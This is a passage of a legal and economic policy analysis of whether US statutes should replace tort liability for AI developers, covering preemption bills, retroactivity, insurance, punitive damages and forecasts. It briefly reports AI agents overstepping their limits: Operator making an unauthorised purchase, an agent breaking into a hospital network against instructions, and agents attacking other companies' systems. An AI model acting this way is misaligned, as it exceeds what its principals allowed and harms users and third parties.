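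Still, courts impose duties on particular groups. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. A court could adapt that duty to chatbots whose users reveal plans to harm someone.

Even a rule of that kind might not "target" developers, because the word suggests singling them out, not merely affecting them. Bullock gives two examples on which courts could disagree. One is a Tennessee law against copying performers' voices, which applies to any technology but was passed because of AI. The other is an older law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies. A judge-made rule looks more like the older law, because judges must decide the disputes that plaintiffs bring rather than choose an industry to regulate.

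The argument therefore fails against *Garcia*, where the duty came from a rule that binds everyone. It would be stronger if an appellate court announced a duty that applied only to AI developers. Even then, the developer would escape only that special duty, and the plaintiff could still ask a jury whether reasonable care required the same precaution.

The argument would also matter more under a broad preemption statute than under the FRONTIER Act, which leaves most tort claims alone. Congress could avoid most of the dispute by naming common law in the exception.

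### Pending suits and past injuries

Congress may change the law while the chatbot suits are still in court. Judges presume that a statute changing liability applies only to later conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Landgraf*, a factory worker in Texas had proved that a colleague sexually harassed her, but the law at the time did not let her recover damages. Congress changed that law during her appeal. The Supreme Court refused to apply the change to her case because it would have attached new consequences to past conduct, and Congress had not clearly called for that.

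The presumption can help plaintiffs or developers. If Congress gave AI developers immunity without mentioning past events, people already injured could generally still sue. If it created a new ground of liability, again without mentioning past events, developers would not ordinarily be liable under it for earlier conduct.

The gun statute explicitly covered pending cases, and the AI LEAD Act explicitly covers past harm, so both overcome the presumption. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. Its preemption section does not mention pending suits, but it forbids states to "enforce" certain requirements. A developer could argue that a court enforces a requirement on the day it awards damages, even for conduct years earlier. The plaintiff would reply that the verb is too ambiguous to be the clear instruction the presumption requires.

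Once Congress has clearly ended a type of claim, the Constitution offers plaintiffs little protection. In *Ileto v. Glock, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit held that Congress needed only a rational reason for ending the claims, and that protecting interstate commerce in guns was one. The court also found that the plaintiffs had no vested property right in their claims before a final judgment, according to the Justice Department's brief in the case.

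Judge Marsha Berzon, dissenting in part in *Ileto v. Glock, Inc*, objected that a pending claim is worth money, since a plaintiff can in effect sell it to the defendant by settling. She relied on *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush* (1982), in which the Supreme Court called a cause of action property that the Due Process Clause protects. Her objection has force, but other courts have generally not accepted it. In *Lawson v. Beretta USA Corp*, another brief on the gun statute, the Justice Department noted that lower courts had repeatedly rejected due process challenges to federal laws that ended pending state claims.

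Developers would have a somewhat better argument against new liability for past conduct if Congress reached back far enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation* (2026) cites *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which the Supreme Court held that a 1992 law could not constitutionally require a company that had stopped mining coal in 1965 to pay millions of dollars towards miners' benefits. But statutes that reach back only a year or two rarely raise serious constitutional problems, and one appeals court accepted seven years. The AI LEAD Act would mostly affect recent injuries, because the chatbots in these suits have been on sale for only a few years.

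Plaintiffs who have finished their cases are much safer. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order federal courts to reopen final judgments. A judgment is not final in this sense during an appeal, so a plaintiff who has won a jury award could still lose it to a sufficiently clear statute. Megan Garcia settled, and a later change in tort law would not ordinarily undo that contract.

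State legislatures sometimes face stricter limits than Congress does. The Texas constitution forbids retroactive laws, and in *Robinson v. Crown Cork & Seal* (2010) the Texas Supreme Court used that ban to strike down a statute that had ended a family's pending asbestos claim against one company. A family suing over a chatbot in Texas might therefore defeat a similar state statute, but it could not use the state constitution against an act of Congress.

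## The arguments for and against replacing tort with statute

Legislatures have wide power to end tort claims over AI, which leaves the question of whether they should. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Juries in fifty states would hold developers to inconsistent duties.
2. Expert bodies set better safety standards than courts do.
3. Open-ended liability discourages companies from releasing useful products.
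4. Tort law cannot deter harms that cost more than a company owns.

Few people rely on all four arguments. The White House and much of the industry stress the first and third, and Dean Ball's certification scheme depends on the second. The fourth comes mainly from economists and legal scholars, many of whom want more regulation of AI and don't want to protect developers from lawsuits.

### Fifty sets of rules

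RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, warned that differences among the states could lead to costly litigation. The rules on shared fault are one example. Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) reports that four states and the District of Columbia give nothing to a plaintiff who was even 1 per cent to blame. Twelve states reduce damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault, however large. Another ten do so only if that fault is below 50 per cent, and 23 only if it is below 51 per cent. A user who was injured by an AI agent, had losses of $1 million and was exactly half to blame would recover $500,000 in 35 states and nothing almost everywhere else.

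But these rules mostly affect who pays after an accident. They seldom change what the developer should have done beforehand, because every state requires reasonable care. Carmakers sell the same car across the country under fifty bodies of tort law. The American Law Institute, the private body behind the Restatements, is also drafting principles on AI liability to help courts, and Ramakrishnan is one of the people working on them.

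Those principles will not bind any court, and two juries in the same state can disagree about identical conduct. Congress could do more to make the law uniform, but it could do so either by abolishing state claims or by replacing them with a single federal claim just as generous to victims, so the desire for uniformity does not settle what the rule should be.

### Experts and juries

The private certifiers that Ball proposes could examine a model before it hurts anyone, while a jury considers a single accident after it has happened. Haykel, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that courts will struggle to define reasonable care while the industry has no settled standards.

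The lack of standards is a problem for experts too. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases and cleared the agent for limited release. Haykel argues that if a leading developer can misjudge its own product, the science may be too immature to justify shielding developers from liability. An audit could also become obsolete within weeks or months.

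Supporters of certification can answer that juries know even less than certifiers, who see many models and can revise their standards. That is a good reason to let juries hear what the certifier decided, as California's SB 813 now does, but a weaker reason to keep the case from them altogether.

### Useful products that never appear

The White House framework of March 2026 urges Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could generate excessive lawsuits, according to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*. Supporters of limits also warn that liability could drive AI development abroad. But a developer that moved abroad and kept selling to Americans could generally still face suits in American courts, although victims might find it harder to collect.

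Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) make the economic case more carefully in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Their argument depends on the fact that courts make mistakes and companies keep only part of the benefit their products bring to society.

For example, a hypothetical AI tool would be worth $100 million to society, but its developer would keep only $5 million of that. The tool has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $200 million accident, and no precaution would reduce that chance. The expected harm is $20 million, so society's expected net gain from the tool's release is $80 million. A court that made no mistakes would never find the developer careless. But if courts wrongly do so after 30 per cent of accidents, the developer's expected liability is $6 million (10 per cent × 30 per cent × $200 million). That is more than the $5 million it would keep, so it doesn't release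 the tool.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that a regulator examine products in advance. In their model, a finding that a product is safe should end liability completely if the regulator never clears an unsafe product by mistake, or if even the unsafe products do more good than harm. Otherwise courts should still award damages, but smaller ones. They think full protection from liability might suit vaccines and other medicines but not aeroplanes.

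This is a serious argument for a safe harbour, but it does not fit the RISE Act or Illinois's failed SB 3444, which would grant immunity in return for disclosure without a regulator deciding whether the product was safe. A frontier model that can help someone carry out a mass poisoning might also do more harm than good without safeguards, in which case the model behind the argument implies that some liability should remain. The argument works better for a narrow product that an expert agency has tested, such as an assistant that reads X-rays.

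### Harms larger than a company's assets

A developer with $10 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected loss to society is $500 million, so a $300 million precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile. But the developer cannot lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its expected liability is only $100 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

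Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In this example, the developer would buy the precaution only if it had at least $30 billion to lose, assuming victims always won their lawsuits. If they had an even chance of winning, no amount of assets would be enough, because the expected liability could never exceed $250 million, less than the price of the precaution. Some frontier developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but a catastrophe could destroy much of that value before victims collected damages.

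Immunity would make the developer's incentives worse, though people who oppose AI lawsuits sometimes treat this example as proof that tort law is useless against catastrophes. The developer's expected liability would fall from $100 million to nothing, so it would refuse even an $80 million precaution that it would buy today. The example supports adding something to tort law, such as a regulation that requires the $300 million precaution.

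The form of liability also affects whether a developer takes precautions. Suppose a developer faces $100 million in expected damages, and the only available precaution costs $75 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the developer $50 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, it would save $100 million, because a careful developer owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Shavell therefore considers the problem of too little precaution less severe under negligence. This is a drawback of strict liability bills such as the ARCH Act, although they also make it easier for victims to win.

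### Liability and regulation together

Shavell had already asked when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which he published in 1984, compares the two on four points:

- **Knowledge.** Liability works better if companies understand their risks better than a regulator does.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better if the harm could exceed a company's assets.
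- **Chance of escaping suit.** Regulation works better if victims often cannot trace or prove the cause of their injuries.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper, because courts act only after someone suffers harm.

Frontier AI scores high on all four factors, so comparing them does not clearly favor tort or statute. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, but they might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* adds that secrecy at many AI laboratories makes it hard to establish who is liable.

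In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows why using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *h* the harm, *y* the company's assets and *q* the chance that victims sue. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company facing only liability instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* × min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of *h* and *y*. It therefore takes too little care unless victims always sue and it can pay in full. A regulator cannot see each company's *h*, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

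The working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives figures for companies whose accidents would cost between $10,000 and $100,000. A regulator acting alone should require each company to spend $86.12 on care. If the companies also face liability, have $80,000 each and expect victims to sue 90 per cent of the time, the best standard falls to $70, because liability leads most of them to spend more than the minimum. But if they have $60,000 each and victims sue half the time, the best standard returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

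That last result is the most useful part of Shavell's work for supporters of displacement. They could argue that once good regulation of catastrophic risks exists, lawsuits over catastrophes would not make anyone more careful. However, the regulation has to exist first, and the model includes only the costs of care and harm, not who compensates the victims. Damages for most AI injuries are also far smaller than a developer's assets. A large developer could pay for the teenager's death and the hospital attack, so the threat of those suits should affect its behaviour.

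### Regulation by insurers

Compulsory insurance could also correct the developer's incentives in the $50 billion example. If the law required full cover, a fair premium would be $500 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it. The developer would then spend $300 million on the precaution to avoid that premium.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution, because otherwise the premium is the same either way. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance could then reduce care, because the developer would no longer be risking even its own $10 billion.

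According to Trout, insurers can sometimes overcome this difficulty by charging riskier customers more, inspecting their safety practices, refusing to cover them or making them bear part of each loss. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information. Trout therefore prefers to require insurance only for catastrophic risks. He favours one specialist insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, and would bar a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

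Joint ownership would give developers a reason to watch one another, since they would share the losses, but it could also tempt them to set easy standards for themselves. The insurer would have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Also, $50 billion is about three times what the Price-Anderson Act provides for a nuclear accident. Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer with complete immunity would have nothing to insure.

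### Punitive damages for near misses

Some catastrophes would be too large for any insurer to cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that courts should charge developers for these risks in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. When an accident showed that a developer had risked a catastrophe, the court would add damages for that risk.

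If a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $100 million, but nobody could ever collect $10 trillion. The same release might also have a 10 per cent chance of causing a related accident that costs $50 million. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay an extra $100 million, which equals the expected loss that tort law would otherwise leave uncovered. The hospital attack might qualify as a near miss, because an agent that breaks into a network against its instructions could be an early sign of worse failures of control.

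Courts would have difficulty doing this under current law. Most states reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of more than about nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in this example is twenty times those damages. Weil could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a much higher ratio and several justices considered the harm the defendant's scheme might have caused. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that the law would have to change and also calls for strict liability. Weil justifies strict liability in *Your AI Breaks It?* by comparing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

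The calculation would be unreliable even if the law allowed it. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the right award would be $100 million, and a jury would have little evidence for choosing between the two figures.

Weil acknowledges other weaknesses. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he concedes that the scheme fails if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first. It is also hard to hold a leading laboratory liable for provoking its rivals into a less careful race. And developers might suppress the warning signs without reducing the danger, for example by blocking their agents from hospital networks but doing nothing about the agents' tendency to exceed instructions. Weil proposes setting damages according to how closely the smaller harm tracks the larger risk, so that developers gain most from precautions that reduce both. That would help, but it would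 make the jury's task even harder.

An economic model by Chen and colleagues partly supports the proposal. They find that making developers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can benefit society, but that regulation can work better against extreme risks.

Scholars who take these risks seriously disagree about how much to rely on tort law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung described it as a gap-filler until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. By February 2026, his proposal combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Neither argument depends on giving developers immunity.

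### Compensation

People who want to keep tort law argue first that it compensates victims. A fine under SB 53 goes to the state, while tort damages go to the person who was hurt. Contracts are a poor substitute. Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* notes that contracts once settled most questions of liability and tort law only filled the gaps. A business customer can still negotiate with a developer over who pays if an agent misbehaves, but injured third parties, such as a hospital and its patients, never had that chance.

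Tort law often compensates people badly, though. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) describes small companies that sell AI legal advice to thousands of people. One repeated error could cost more than such a company owns. Its customers would need a lawyer to sue, and they use AI because they cannot afford one. The paper recommends liability insurance, and Haykel discusses funds that would pay victims without proof of fault. A well-financed fund could serve many victims better than a lawsuit, but most of the bills that would limit developers' liability do not create one.

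### Information

Lawsuits also reveal facts that companies would prefer to keep private, since a plaintiff can demand test results and internal messages. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues for applying product liability to AI, partly so that suits keep producing information and deterring harm while regulators learn to monitor AI products after release. She draws on the regulation of medical products, where federal oversight and tort suits have long operated together.

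Many cases settle before the public learns much, as Garcia's did. Tort law may also discourage developers from looking for dangers. If a developer tests whether its model can help a poisoner, the results could become the best evidence for the victims' families, and the developer can avoid creating that evidence by not running the test. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects and notes that society relies heavily on developers to discover their own models' risks. He concludes that government or neutral experts urgently need the power to investigate frontier AI before it causes harm.

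A developer can be negligent for failing to run a test that a reasonable company would have run, so ignorance is not a complete defence. But the plaintiff must then prove what the missing test would have found. Regulation that required developers to test and keep records would make tort law work better by removing much of the advantage of not testing. *Catastrophic Liability* proposes detailed safety documentation partly for this reason.

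### Speed

A duty of reasonable care applies to a new product from the day of its release, even if no legislature has defined the product. Negligence law already covered AI agents when they began attacking other companies' systems in 2026, while members of Congress had to draft new bills. As Ramakrishnan observes, tort law will largely govern frontier AI as long as regulation remains weak.

However, courts are slow to establish what reasonable care requires. More than two years after Megan Garcia sued, no appellate court has ruled on a chatbot developer's liability. Defenders of tort law can reply that companies respond to lawsuits before they lose them. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18 in November 2025, when no court had found it liable, though regulators were also pressing it.

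### Care beyond the minimum

A company that only has to obey a regulation has no legal reason to do more. For example, a regulator might require $20 million of safeguards on an office agent, while the developer's engineers know of a further $30 million safeguard, unknown to the regulator, that would prevent $60 million of expected injuries. The developer will add the safeguard if it expects to pay for those injuries, but if compliance gives it immunity, it saves $30 million by leaving the safeguard out.

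The main objection is that an uncertain standard can also produce too much caution. A developer that fears unpredictable verdicts might spend $30 million to prevent $5 million of injuries, or remove a useful feature. Legislators could reduce that danger by telling courts to give weight to compliance, or by limiting damages against a developer that an expert regulator had cleared, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest for some products. Either change would leave a careful developer better off than a careless one. The incentive to take care would still weaken as the possible harm approached the developer's assets, so it would do more to prevent another hospital attack than a disaster that could bankrupt the company.

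## Which kind of statute is likely to pass

In 2025 and 2026, supporters of overriding state AI laws had Republican majorities in both chambers and the president's support, but they did not pass a law to do so. From January 2027 they will face a Democratic Congress. A federal law that bars tort claims over AI is very unlikely in the next two years. A federal law that replaces some state safety statutes but leaves tort alone is possible, and the states will probably add more liability than they remove.

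### The record so far

The ten-year moratorium came closest to becoming law, because it passed the House inside a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Blackburn then abandoned her compromise with Cruz and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. He soon returned to the idea, saying in September that it was "not at all dead" (Butler 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*).

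Republicans were circulating new preemption language in November 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They considered adding it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year, so it attracts proposals that could not pass alone. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that this attempt failed too. By March 2026 the White House and House Republican leaders had turned to a package of children's online safety bills, according to *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (PYMNTS). That plan has not produced a preemption law either.

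All three attempts relied on a bill that legislators wanted for other reasons, which suggests that preemption lacked the votes to pass on its own. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a more direct bargain in their draft Great American AI Act, with federal safety rules in return for a three-year limit on state laws about AI development.

Few people outside the industry liked the bargain. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, but the leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", and the leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions answered with a "hard no" (both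 quoted in Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). In a joint letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down state laws.

These critics were defending the power of state legislatures. The draft already protected common-law remedies, so tort was not what they were fighting over.

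The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined AI package. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027. Trahan published a summary of her rewrite on 19 November and promised the full text later, so she is presumably preparing for the next Congress.

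### Who can pass or block a bill after the midterms

Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats will therefore chair the committees and choose which bills reach a vote. They will need four Republican votes to end debate on most bills in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

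Democrats plan to require independent testing of advanced AI, strengthen consumer protection and perhaps clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The report identified no specific bill, and clarifying responsibility could mean more liability or less. Some incoming committee leaders are also resisting a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Liability bills could easily get caught in that dispute, since the judiciary and commerce committees both have a claim to them.

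President Trump argues that regulation could slow the United States in its race with China. In February 2026 his staff told Utah's Senate majority leader that they were "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate. Yet shortly before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders, who plans several AI bills, thinks Trump may be persuadable on safety because he changes his mind so often.

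Some Republicans want more liability. Hawley has sponsored both the AI LEAD Act and the bill on hacking by AI agents, and said the first would let "parents—and any consumer" sue. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposed the AI LEAD Act and doubted that it would pass as written. The law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* was similarly doubtful about Blackburn's draft, but expected its liability provisions to reappear in narrower bills. Durbin, the AI LEAD Act's leading Democrat, did not seek re-election, so Hawley will need a new partner.

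Democrats could now copy the Republicans' tactic and attach a liability provision to the defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. But Trump vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. A federal statute creating a narrow claim, for children harmed by chatbots or companies hacked by AI agents, has perhaps a 15 per cent chance of becoming law before the next Congress ends on 3 January 2029. A general product liability statute for AI is much less likely to pass by then.

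### What each interest wants on liability

Leading developers disagreed over SB 3444, Illinois's failed immunity bill, which OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also says its own federal draft leaves state common law in place.

A split like this makes it harder for legislators to write a bill the whole industry will support. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing their bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to anonymous sources cited by the news site Punchbowl and relayed by Newsquawk (2026). The disagreements may not have concerned liability.

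Trade groups complain mostly about inconsistent state statutes. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they need to do it. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he told a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as companies adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Even if the figure is right, it concerns state AI statutes and is of little use in assessing negligence suits.

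The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how developers build models. Under that principle, the families in the mass poisoning would seek damages from the poisoner, who has no money. The principle does not settle whether they could also sue a careless developer.

Plaintiffs' lawyers have the clearest position. Their national association endorsed the AI LEAD Act and campaigns against immunity for other industries. Its political donations go overwhelmingly to Democrats, which gives their new majorities another reason not to schedule a vote on immunity for AI developers.

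AI safety groups oppose immunity too, but differ over how much they emphasise lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for catastrophes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* concentrates on preemption and oversight, and also criticises the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A group with that view might accept some preemption in return for strict federal rules.

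State attorneys general mainly want to keep their power to enforce state law. After Trump threatened in a December 2025 order to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also resisted federal preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Democrats have since won attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which may bring more consumer-protection suits like the eight that states filed against OpenAI in October.

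Most polls are about regulation in general. In an Annenberg survey cited by Hendrix, 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. Neither result shows whether people prefer lawsuits to regulation. The Illinois poll on exempting AI companies from liability is more relevant, though its question left out the bill's conditions. A politician could reasonably conclude that "immunity for AI companies" is a bad slogan, but it is harder to tell what voters would think of a cap on damages combined with a compensation fund.

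### A federal law that bars tort claims

The chance that Congress will bar ordinary negligence and defective-design claims against frontier developers by January 2029 is about 3 per cent. Even the politicians and companies most eager to override state law have usually proposed keeping general tort law. The RISE Act is a narrow exception, and its sponsor, Senator Lummis, did not seek re-election.

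A partial bar has a somewhat better chance, perhaps 5 per cent. The most likely version would follow the White House's recommendation on a "third party's unlawful conduct" and protect developers when criminals misuse their models. Trump could demand it in exchange for signing a Democratic safety bill. But Democrats would have to explain to victims' families why they had accepted it, and many Democrats oppose the similar law that protects gunmakers.

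Immunity for the organisations that assess models is more likely to pass than immunity for developers. The FRONTIER Act already includes it, and Congress could pass it with little public attention if Trahan's rewrite keeps it.

### A federal law that overrides state frontier statutes but leaves tort

This outcome has roughly a 30 per cent chance by January 2029. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. Three states have already written much of the text. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the state frontier laws address catastrophic risks.

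The two sides still have to agree on whether states may set stricter rules than the federal ones. Many Democrats will object if the bill forbids this, as the FRONTIER Act's original version does. Under Trahan's rewrite, which allows it, companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules and would gain much less from the bill. Obernolte has not accepted that change, and Trump would have little reason to sign the rewritten bill unless he wanted the safety rules themselves. But with Democrats in control, a federal minimum is about twice as likely to pass as a law that bars stricter state rules.

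Delay probably favours the states. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect in January 2027, and once companies have paid to comply with them, overriding them will save less money.

The administration can weaken state statutes without Congress. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices to consumers. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts statutes like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority, according to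 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A legislature can repeal a statute to avoid a lawsuit or protect its federal funding, but a family's negligence claim is less exposed to that pressure.

### State laws that grant or remove protection

By January 2029, at least one more state will almost certainly have made it easier to sue over some AI injuries, most likely injuries to children from chatbots. The chance that any state will give frontier developers strong protection from negligence suits is about 15 per cent.

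So far, legislators have generally taken liability protection out of bills, as in California, or let the bills die, as in Illinois. Ohio's bill to create a safe harbour for verified products is still pending but will lapse when the legislature's term ends on 31 December 2026. If its sponsors reintroduce it, they will have to deal with a new Democratic attorney general, whose office would police the verifiers.

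The midterms also gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, so there will be many opportunities to add a right to sue. Having fifty legislatures also raises the chance of a strong safe harbour, because a developer needs only one of them to agree, though that state's law might not protect the developer from claims by people injured in other states.

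### What could change these forecasts

If a large verdict went to the family of a teenager who died, the first legislative response would probably favor plaintiffs, because nearly every preemption proposal already makes an exception for children. Legislators would be more likely to write that liability into statute than to override it. A multibillion-dollar award over a third party's crime, perhaps in the Florida State University case, would give developers a much stronger argument for the White House's proposal on third-party misuse.

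A disaster could lead to immunity faster than a verdict could. Eleven days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the president signed a law that limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a public fund for victims. People who claimed from the fund generally gave up their right to sue the airlines. If a mass poisoning threatened to bankrupt a developer that the government and thousands of businesses relied on, Congress might likewise limit the developer's liability and set up a fund for victims who agreed not to sue. Much would depend on whether the public saw the developer as another victim of the poisoner, as many Americans saw the airlines, or blamed it for ignoring its own failed tests.

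Insurers could also prompt Congress to legislate. Since January 2026 they have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude injuries involving generative AI from general business policies. Those exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. If hospitals, banks and manufacturers stopped buying AI agents because they couldn't get coverage, developers could credibly tell Congress that liability was keeping a useful product off the market. A Democratic Congress would probably try compulsory insurance and a cap on damages, as one did for nuclear power, before it considered ending the claims altogether.
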